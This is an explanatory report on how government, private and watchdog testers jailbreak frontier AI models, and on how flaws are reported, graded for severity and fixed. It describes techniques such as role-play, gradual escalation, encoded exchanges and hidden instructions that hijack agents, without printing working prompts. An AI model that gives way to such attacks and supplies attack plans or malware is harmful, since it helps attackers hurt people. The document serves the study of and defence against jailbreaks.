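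AISI's description suggests a method somewhere between a universal jailbreak and a jailbreak for one task. It worked across several kinds of question, but at that point it could not get the model through the long tasks that would worry a defender most. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore a correct summary of the bounty, but it is misleading when applied to all the testing on Fable 5.

Universality may not suit a yes-or-no label. In a draft severity scale published a few weeks later, Anthropic grades it by how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. For the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A jailbreak could be fairly broad without being critical, so the findings for the two releases are difficult to compare.

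AISI said that the hours it spent were not a measure of how robust Fable 5 was relative to other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Fable 5 gave way on single questions in "a few hours" and GPT-5.5 took six, but this does not show that the two were about equally weak. The GPT-5.5 attack worked on everything OpenAI supplied, including agentic tasks, and the Fable 5 attack did not.

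Another outside partner put harmful single questions to Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. AISI got past the same launch safeguards in about an afternoon and obtained answers to single questions. AISI probably succeeded because it could invent an attack for those particular safeguards. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly met that expectation for complete agentic tasks, at least until the release, but not for single questions.

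### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

Unlike these testers, who all had the developers' help, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had none when it tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its report, dated October 16 and published on November 18, is titled *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The investigators used the consumer versions on sale at the time. FedScoop reported that the developers did not know about the tests while they were under way, and that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, described the accounts as paid and based in the United States.

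The GAO randomly assigned two products to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators bypassed the safeguards with well-known jailbreaks such as role-play and gradual escalation. They obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which product gave which answers.

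The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable", based on research, site visits and expert advice. But the investigators had put the plans together themselves, partly from outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that the chatbots also made mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match the intended event. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that this comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the products.

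All four companies heard about the results before publication and sent written responses, but they may not have learned enough to act on them. In an October letter, Anthropic asked the GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. AISI and CAISI give developers the attack itself, whereas the GAO set out to inform Congress, and a report that alarms legislators may still be too vague for engineers to use.

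OpenAI evidently had more information, because it reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It said that three of the original responses, less than 1%, fell short of its policies and that the newer model refused the prompts behind them. The GAO still counted the exercise as a successful attack on ChatGPT. They can both be right, because the GAO asked whether the answers together would help somebody plan an attack, while OpenAI judged each answer separately against its policies. A patient user can assemble a plan from hundreds of permitted answers and a handful of forbidden ones. If that happened here, the main weakness was in how whole conversations were monitored, and stricter refusals of single questions would do little to fix it.

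The GAO's investigators probably did not discover any technique that was new to the companies. They showed that old techniques still worked on products that millions of people could buy. Xander Davies offers a likely reason in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI. For one model, his testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow category of biological requests, where companies had put their effort, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to this kind of targeted investment and very little to models becoming more intelligent, so safeguards for a category that nobody has worked on are likely to stay weak even in a much better model.

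OpenAI argued that account bans would probably stop an outsider from developing a jailbreak. AISI could not check this because the bans were switched off for its testing, but the GAO's investigators used normal accounts. Only one of the four companies suspended an account, and it did so after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's argument was about biological weapons and SpaceXAI says that it treats paid American accounts as lower risk. Even so, if account bans were as strong a defence as OpenAI suggested, up to 12 hours of testing on each of four products should have led to more than one late suspension.

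### What counts as a missed flaw

Saying that a developer missed a flaw implies that the developer had looked for the flaw, or should have, and did not know about it. Some published findings do not clearly meet that standard. AISI and CAISI attacked early prototypes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company might well have found a hole in an unfinished safeguard in its next round of tests. In other cases, a company may have known about a weakness and decided that it was minor or that the repair could wait.

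The government testers had Anthropic's record of known vulnerabilities, so they had little reason to spend weeks finding the same ones again. The vulnerabilities Anthropic described as their discoveries were therefore probably new to the company. OpenAI's list of what it shared with AISI includes no similar record, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI says only that the jailbreak existed and how long it took to develop.

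The findings also vary in how realistic the tests were, from the GAO's use of ordinary accounts to AISI's 2025 attacks on single components. The GAO's test was the most realistic but gave the least evidence of anything new. Only the ChatGPT Agent case offers both realism and strong evidence of a new finding, which is why so much of the argument for government testing relies on it.

Published results are also biased toward successful attacks. A team that spends three weeks trying to break a safeguard and fails has learned something useful but has no flaw to announce. Companies do publish failed attempts by their own contractors, as Anthropic did with 10a Labs, because they make the safeguards look strong. Failures by government testers are rarely published. Davies says that AISI has jailbroken every model it has tried, so it may not have had any complete failures to report. But a universal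 jailbreak at the end of a project doesn't show how many earlier approaches failed. CAISI has not published a comparable record.

Private testers may also have been able to find the flaws that developers missed. With Fable 5's safeguards, the private firm Trajectory Labs was slower than AISI, but in five days it got about as far as AISI had in its first few hours and the start of the next stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both praise the governments' expertise in national security, but none of the flaws they describe seems to have required secret knowledge. Testers needed skill in attacking AI systems, some knowledge of biology or conventional hacking, and time. However, companies would be least able to publish findings that depended on classified information, so the absence of such findings proves little.

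The evidence does support the narrower claim that capable outsiders, given time and good access, keep finding serious weaknesses after a developer has tested extensively. Government teams have been among the most productive. They found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that its developer did not know about, and probably did the same with Anthropic's classifiers. It is still unclear how much worse off the companies would have been with equally good private testers instead.

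### The leaderboard that found nothing

*AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), describes the tests behind the ranking that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This independent team's failure to find one could suggest that AISI's partial success against Fable 5 depended on privileged access.

The method makes that unlikely. The researchers gathered 67 known jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced specialist. They tried each attack on a small sample of harmful requests, discarded the attacks that failed, and ran the rest on the full set of 72 requests in each domain. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. All the attacks were static, meaning that the researchers did not adapt the text to the model's replies.

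The leaderboard excluded dynamic attacks, which use each reply to improve the next attempt, because they cost much more to run. This ruled out Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI had introduced in February to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. AISI is best known for dynamic attacks. The leaderboard also tested only written answers in a chat, not agentic tasks.

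In the spring, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but Timm and colleagues found none when they tested it around the end of June. OpenAI's changes may have blocked the jailbreak by then, or static attacks may never have been able to find it. Either way, a clean result on the leaderboard doesn't rule out that a universal jailbreak existed a few months earlier.

The size of the random sample is another reason for caution. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked as universal jailbreaks against a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts therefore rules out only rates above roughly 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. The researchers count more than 100 million valid combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number may well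 be zero, and the specialist's 500 attacks also failed, but the random sample alone can't show that no combination works.

The automatic graders also made the test slightly stricter. In the cyber domain, they missed about 11% of the successes that human judges identified. An attack that worked on 80% of requests would therefore score around 71%, below the 75% threshold.

The two teams also tested Fable 5 at different times. AISI attacked the safeguards in place at the model's launch in early June. Anthropic then suspended the model and restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). FAR.AI tested it two weeks later. Anthropic had said that it would keep changing its defences, so the two teams may not have faced the same ones.

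The leaderboard is still useful for what it was designed to test, which is whether models resist cheap and widely available attacks. The random search alone found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and the gap between it and Fable 5 is too large to explain away. The leaderboard paper says that passing its standard does not make a model secure. Its result is compatible with AISI's because Fable 5 can stop people who reuse known tricks while a team of specialists who can develop new ones gets further.

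### A comparison that would settle the question

In a better test, the developer would freeze one version of its model and safeguards before the government team arrives and give a third party a sealed list of every flaw it knows about. Anthropic currently shows testers the known vulnerabilities at the start. This helps them find new flaws efficiently, but makes it impossible to measure how much they would have found on their own.

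Three teams would then attack the frozen version for the same number of hours: a government team with deep access, a private team with the same access, and a second government team with only an ordinary account. All three would use the same harmful requests and the same threshold for success, and graders would not know which team produced each answer. Comparing the first two teams would show whether governments contribute something that a good contractor would not, and comparing the two government teams would show how much the results depend on access. Any flaw found with deep access would also need a second trial on the released product, with account bans switched on.

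When the third party opens the developer's list, its overlap with the testers' findings is more informative than the number of findings. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the developer knew of *a* flaws, the testers found *b*, and *m* were on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Suppose the developer lists 40 flaws and the government team finds 12. If 9 of the 12 were already on the developer's list, the estimated total is about 53, of which the two sides together know 43. If only 2 were on the list, the estimate rises to 240, which would leave about 190 flaws that neither side has found. The testers report 12 flaws in both cases, but the developer should be far more worried about its own testing in the second.

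The estimate assumes that the two teams search independently and that all flaws are about equally hard to find, but neither assumption is quite true. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Jailbreaks are also hard to count, because twenty rewordings of one trick may be a single flaw or several. The teams would have to agree on counting rules in advance and repeat the exercise on several models before anyone could generalise from it. They would also have to commit to publishing the results whether or not anyone found a flaw.

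Developers may not want to freeze a model for weeks when rivals are close behind, and a sealed list of its weaknesses would be valuable to anyone who stole it. It would be much easier to add one line to each vulnerability report in which the developer states whether it already knew of the flaw and, if so, since when. OpenAI could have done this for AISI's dozen or so reports in 2025 without revealing any technical details.

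## Writing the report and agreeing how serious the flaw is

A tester who finds a flaw has to describe it well enough for the developer's engineers to reproduce it, and the two sides then have to agree how urgently it needs fixing. Testers and developers broadly agree on what the description should contain, though many reports fall short. Agreeing on severity is harder, because the developer usually decides it and has reasons to rate it low.

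### What developers need and seldom get

AISI and CAISI send their reports in confidence, so the best evidence on what makes a report usable comes from the forms other people use to report flaws. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and groups that keep databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, and none worked for AISI or CAISI.

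The shortest form, which OpenAI offers through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Longer forms did not always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's form covered 19 kinds, while a 29-field framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered 21. OpenAI's seven-field form covered 11, but its longer form for ordinary users to report bad content covered only 8.

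Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the location, which matters for local law. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The name alone is not much help because "Claude", for example, refers to several families of models, each with its own versions and modes. People reach them through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface (API) or inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Safeguards may differ between these routes, so an engineer who tries the attack through the wrong one may see it fail and close the report.

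Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. The people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first. A jailbreak that is already on social media, for example, needs to be fixed before next month's update.

These gaps exist partly because reporters wanted short forms, while developers wanted enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues tried to satisfy both with their own form, also called FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers about harm and intent determine which questions appear next. If the report involves abuse material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities,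 because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found. They complained that some terms were ambiguous and that there was no "unknown" option, so reporters who weren't sure of an answer had to guess. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

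Government testers avoid some of these problems because they know whom to contact and have often discussed the system with its engineers. But they are more likely to be testing something unusual, such as a prototype classifier or a model with account bans switched off. If they give only the model's public name, they may mislead the developer more than an ordinary user would.

### An invented report

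Suppose that a government tester is attacking Kestrel 4, an invented model from an invented company. She leads it gradually from harmless questions to a forbidden one, and it writes working parts of a ransomware program. Her report might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Kestrel 4, build of March 3 | A later build may already behave differently |
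| Access route | API, ordinary paid account | Shows which classifiers and monitors were running |
| Settings | Extended reasoning on, tools off, default randomness | Each of these can change the answer |
| Policy violated | Ban on developing malware | Settles whether this is a flaw at all |
| Steps to reproduce | Full text of a six-message conversation, in an encrypted file | Lets engineers repeat the attack |
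| Success rate | 10 of 20 new conversations, all with the same request and wording | Shows how many attempts a fair retest needs |
| Other systems | Also worked on Kestrel 3; not tried on other companies' models | Shows where else to look |
| Public status | Known only to the testing team | Helps set the deadline |

The steps to reproduce the flaw are the part of the report a developer needs most. Anthropic's bug bounty pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the flaw. When an attack takes several messages, the tester has to include all of them. Microsoft has described a gradual attack called Crescendo that could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Kumari in *Explained*. An engineer who received only the last message would probably see the model refuse it.

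Naming the policy is easy for ransomware but can be difficult in other cases. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It aims to block all prohibited requests, including those for ransomware, and all high-risk dual-use requests, which include much of the daily work of professional security testers. It also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin. A tester who gets one of these low-risk or benign requests answered has bypassed a classifier but has not obtained anything Anthropic is very worried about.

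When Fable 5 finds a software vulnerability on request, Anthropic considers this low-risk if other widely available models could also find the vulnerability, and high-risk if they could not. A tester who reports such a case therefore needs to give the same task to several other models and include the results. Otherwise the developer can reasonably reply that the tester has not shown a violation.

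### What 10 successes in 20 attempts show

The best estimate of the Kestrel attack's success rate is 50%, but another 20 attempts would probably give a different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of attempts. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 0.11. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval from 28% to 72%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 30% to 70%. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

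The developer can conclude that the attack's success was not a rare lapse. If the true success rate were 10%, a tester would see ten or more successes in 20 attempts less than once in 100,000 such tests. The developer can also conclude that a persistent attacker will very likely succeed. Even at 30%, the bottom of the interval, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

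Whether an attack succeeds 30% or 70% of the time hardly matters if the attacker can keep trying. It matters more in agent hijacking, where an attacker may get only one chance at each victim. If 1,000 agents read an email with hidden instructions, the attacker might control about 300 of them at the lower rate and about 700 at the higher one.

The developer can't conclude that this attack, which worked 10 times in 20, is more reliable than another that worked 7 times in 20, because chance alone could easily produce that gap. For the same reason, engineers who rerun the attack 20 times and count seven successes have confirmed the report and have no grounds for calling it exaggerated. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many attempts. Even with 100 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% interval would run from 43% to 57%.

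The interval covers only chance variation from repeating the same test. The tester used one request, so her figure may not apply to others. If she had tried 20 different requests once each, ten successes could mean that every request works half the time, or that ten always work and ten never do. The second pattern would suggest that the safeguards don't cover some requests, and engineers would look for the flaw in a different place.

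She would also overstate the rate if she had kept improving the wording during the 20 attempts until it worked and then counted only the good run. Graders also make mistakes when judging which attempts succeeded, as FAR.AI's automatic graders did. A report should therefore give the actual counts, the rule for choosing the attempts and the grading method, not just "50%".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

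A success rate shows how often an attack works, but not how much damage it could do. For ordinary software, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates bugs from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI needs something similar because nobody will ever eliminate jailbreaks completely, so organisations have to decide which ones to deal with first. AI developers did not even have a common measure of how strong their safeguards were. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says they usually compared each model with its predecessor.

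In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after a dispute over one jailbreak ended with the US government forcing Fable 5 offline. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes that companies and governments will use it to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. It covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help with most of AISI's 2025 reports to OpenAI, which concerned biological misuse.

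Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
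- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. If it works on only a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack once he knows it. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already covers expertise in hacking.
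- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The graders add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

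After adding up the scores, the graders may use their judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, even through a narrow or unreliable jailbreak. They might also raise it if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another unfixed flaw to do more harm.

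The invented Kestrel report would be hard to grade on this scale. The tester tried only one request, so she has little evidence of breadth. The capability gain depends on whether the ransomware is better than what criminals can already buy, which she didn't check. For the developer to accept her grade, she needs to try the technique on several other tasks and have a malware specialist compare the ransomware with existing tools.

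Risk assessors usually multiply the harm from an event by its probability, so the result stays low if either is very low. Because this scale adds its scores instead, a jailbreak that gives attackers only slightly more than they already had can still get a fairly high total if it is broad, easy and public, and graders are not allowed to lower the resulting level. They can raise the level if a powerful jailbreak gets too low a total because it is narrow, difficult and secret. The scale is therefore more likely to overrate a jailbreak than to underrate it, which is the safer mistake as long as the developer has enough staff to handle the extra work.

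Scoring discoverability is especially awkward for government testers. If AISI finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer, the jailbreak can score 0 for discoverability, but that score would rise sharply if someone leaked the technique. The flaw could then move up a severity level even though the model had not changed. A developer that postponed the fix because of the original low grade would be relying on everyone involved to keep the technique secret.

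### How Log4Shell goes from severe to harmless

Anthropic uses a real vulnerability, Log4Shell, to show how a grade can change over time. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs, and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month and getting it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could.

The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into systems whose owners did not know they were vulnerable. Even if the jailbreak had worked only for Log4Shell and so scored 0 for breadth, the graders could have raised its level because it revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

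Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The scores themselves have changed, so this does not break the rule against lowering a level, which applies only to the graders' judgement after they have added up the scores.

A moving baseline is sensible for setting priorities, since blocking something that any free scanner can do protects nobody. But the rating depends heavily on what counts as already available. Anthropic's list includes scanners, public attack tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". If that last category includes other companies' poorly protected models, a jailbreak of a well-protected model may score zero because a less protected one would have answered. Two developers with equally poorly protected models could each cite the other's model and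 grade all their own jailbreaks as informational.

FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests this could happen in practice, since an attacker can already get whatever the two weakest models on it can provide. Every grade should at least come with a date and a list of the tools and models the graders used for comparison.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar scale that addresses some of these problems. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four axes, much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should stop a weak jailbreak from earning a high rating just because it is broad and public. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and developers should still deal with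 it through their normal procedures.

The highest score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. Government testers can often measure this because developers give them a helpful-only model for comparison. They may be less happy with the ease-of-discovery axis, which gives a technique zero if finding it took special access, a lot of money or specialised computing infrastructure. Much of what AISI and CAISI found in 2025 would probably have scored zero there. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

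### The axes from the Center for a New American Security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed its own four axes on June 26, shortly before Anthropic published its draft. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum suggests judging a jailbreak by its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. He describes a range for each axis but does not assign points or a total score.

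| Question | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What new harm does it make possible? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cyber only | Universality, including across fields such as cyber and biology |
| How long a task will the model carry out? | No separate axis | Depth: one answer, a conversation or a long agentic task |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
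| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the main addition. Without it, graders would struggle to describe a jailbreak like AISI's for Fable 5, which worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks.

The two schemes would give this hypothetical flaw different severity ratings. Someone publishes a prompt that makes a company's AI agent break into websites running outdated software. The agent works alone for hundreds of steps and can attack many kinds of site. However, a free model that anyone can download does this equally well without a jailbreak.

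On the CJS scale, the attacker has gained nothing, so the flaw is CJS-0 and assessors don't score the other axes. On the CNAS axes, the flaw scores low on unlocks but gets the top score for depth and diffusion, and it works on many requests within its field. An assessor using these axes would find it hard to dismiss the flaw as informational.

The CJS grade is the better guide to how much damage this prompt can do today, since criminals can use the free model instead. But it doesn't show that the company's safeguards failed at every one of several hundred steps. If the company puts the same safeguards on a much more capable model next month, the same prompt could be extremely dangerous. A developer would do well to record all the scores, even when the capability gain is zero, so that it can find these cases again before its next release.

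### Who should decide the grade

Hayum wants the government's response to match the severity of the jailbreak. The responses would range from a simple patch, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public altogether. A high severity grade could therefore be extremely expensive for a developer, and at present developers usually assign the grade themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object strongly to this. They write that companies grade jailbreaks against rubrics that are often secret and differ so much that a flaw one company considers most serious might barely matter to another. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They may also worry about lawsuits, because legal scholars have warned that a developer's written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff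 prove negligence. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies still dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection. It stops a developer from overriding the total, but a developer that wants a low grade can still give low scores, because the scores are also matters of judgement. A zero for capability gain ends the process, so arguments over severity will probably focus on that score.

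The main reply is that developers know their own systems best, which is clearly true for some questions. Only the developer can see whether its monitoring flagged the attack, whether a fix is feasible within days, and whether the flaw could combine with others it hasn't fixed. The last two are among Anthropic's reasons for raising a flaw's severity level, so an outsider working alone would sometimes rate a flaw too low. Outside testers have interests too. A bounty hunter may earn more for a critical finding, and a government institute that has to justify its budget would rather announce a serious flaw than a trivial one.

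But knowing the system doesn't help much in judging capability gain, which depends on what attackers can already do without it. An intelligence agency that watches criminal and foreign hackers probably knows more about that than an AI company does. For biological flaws, the best judge may be a microbiologist with no connection to the testers or the developer. This suggests that the developer should supply the facts about its safeguards and someone else should decide how much the output would help an attacker.

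Among other remedies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to check a grade against it. Anthropic's draft partly does this for cyberattacks. The risk of helping attackers is small, because a rubric describes results, not methods. A public rubric would also help honest reporters see in advance what evidence they need to provide.

They also want reporters to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrode the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision personally and count it in published statistics, so habitually undergrading flaws would hurt a company's reputation. This would require fairly few resources, and the figures would not reveal how any attack works. However, a company that receives only a few serious reports a year might never have enough appeals for the statistics to show a pattern.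 The flaw may also remain unfixed during an appeal. The sensible rule would be to treat a disputed flaw at the higher of the two grades until the expert decides.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would hand the grading to a third-party clearinghouse, which would apply one rubric to every company and bring in specialists to check dangerous outputs. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, is already a small version of this. It grades jailbreaks of other companies' models on a public scale from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. Neither CJS nor the CNAS proposal scores the number of vendors affected, although a technique that works on five companies' models is a bigger problem than one that works on a single model. 0DIN's checks are quick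 and consistent because they look for expected content in the answers, but an answer that covers the right topics might pass even if it gets important details wrong.

CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Both have the expertise, and the NSA can take classified information about attackers into account. But when CAISI's own testers had found the flaw, CAISI would be assessing its own finding, which is the same conflict of interest that critics see in the developers. The NSA's director also decides which models the executive order covers, so the NSA would have a great deal of influence over whether a company can sell its product.

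A clearinghouse could take years to set up, but a developer and a government tester could immediately start scoring each flaw separately before they discuss it, and keep both sets of scores. If they usually agreed, self-grading would be less of a worry than its critics think. If the developer's scores were consistently lower, the two sides could see on which axis and by how much.

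## Fixing the flaw and testing the fix

Once a developer accepts a report, its engineers choose which part of the system to change. Their choice affects how soon users are protected, how many similar attacks the fix stops and how many harmless requests it blocks. Confirming that the fix works then takes many more attempts than showing that the attack worked.

### From one-day corrections to redesigns

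Mistakes in ordinary software are usually the quickest to fix. OpenAI corrected the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report. The attack needed several steps to work in sequence, so engineers could stop it by breaking one of them. Making the model immune to agent hijacking would have been much harder.

Wrong product settings, like those that let harmful text bypass OpenAI's moderation, can also be quick to correct. Engineers can send the text through existing moderation without training anything. Finding every route around moderation is difficult, though, since any new feature may add another.

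Some of AISI's reports led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its rules against users. OpenAI gives no details of those corrections, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later measure of this kind. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses most security requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. Other customers notice no difference, and the rule does not stop attackers OpenAI has not yet identified, including one who has just opened a new account.

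Retraining a classifier takes longer. Engineers collect examples of the attack, add harmless text that resembles it, train a new version and check how much ordinary traffic it blocks. OpenAI did focused training on its classifiers after some of AISI's reports. Retraining the main model is slower still, so developers tend to save it for the next release. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the classifiers around the model, and for GPT-6 Astra, in September, it put more work into the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, the share of requests refused rose from 59% with GPT-5.6 to 91.5% with GPT-6 Astra. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models.

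The most expensive fix is a redesign. Anthropic undertook one after the government testers found a universal jailbreak in 2025 that encoded harmful exchanges in a form its detectors missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, shows why retraining might not have been enough. The older system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, innocent text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. A classifier that checks only the answer can't recognise such a code, however well it is trained.

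Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. They do not say that the government testers' jailbreak prompted this change, but the weaknesses match closely, and they thank AISI and CAISI for attacking versions of the system.

### Blocking one attack or closing the class

A developer can stop a reported jailbreak and close the report by teaching a classifier to recognise the jailbreak's wording, but an attacker who rewrites a few sentences may get through again. A broader fix removes the weakness that all the rewritten versions exploit. The model will refuse the original attack after either fix, so a tester also has to try variants to tell which one the developer made.

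In the invented Kestrel 4 report, a tester leads the model step by step to write ransomware and succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts. After the company announces a fix, the original conversation fails in all 20 attempts. She then changes one thing at a time. She rewords every message but keeps the same steps, asks for a different kind of malware, makes the conversation longer, and tries another access route. If the reworded version fails but the request for different malware succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, the company has probably taught the system to spot ransomware without dealing with gradual escalation. If all the variants fail, she has reasonable evidence that the fix is broader.

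She should also withhold some variants. If she shares them all, the company may train the classifier on them, and the next test will measure only how well it learned those examples. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra. Half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

OpenAI also replayed old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new methods. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added further protections against those.

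For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence suggests that the fixes were narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with all the safeguards running, the best universal jailbreak from the company's automated search at first let the model solve 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After OpenAI did more work on the safeguards, the model solved none with that jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, which suggests it did not think OpenAI had blocked the whole class of jailbreaks.

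A fix that some attacks get past can still be useful if it forces attackers to disguise the exchange so heavily that the model gives worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A jailbreak does not always make the model much worse at a task. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's jailbreak, against 83.6% without a jailbreak. A tester should therefore report both whether a variant gets through and how good the answers are.

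### Weekly rounds of attack and repair

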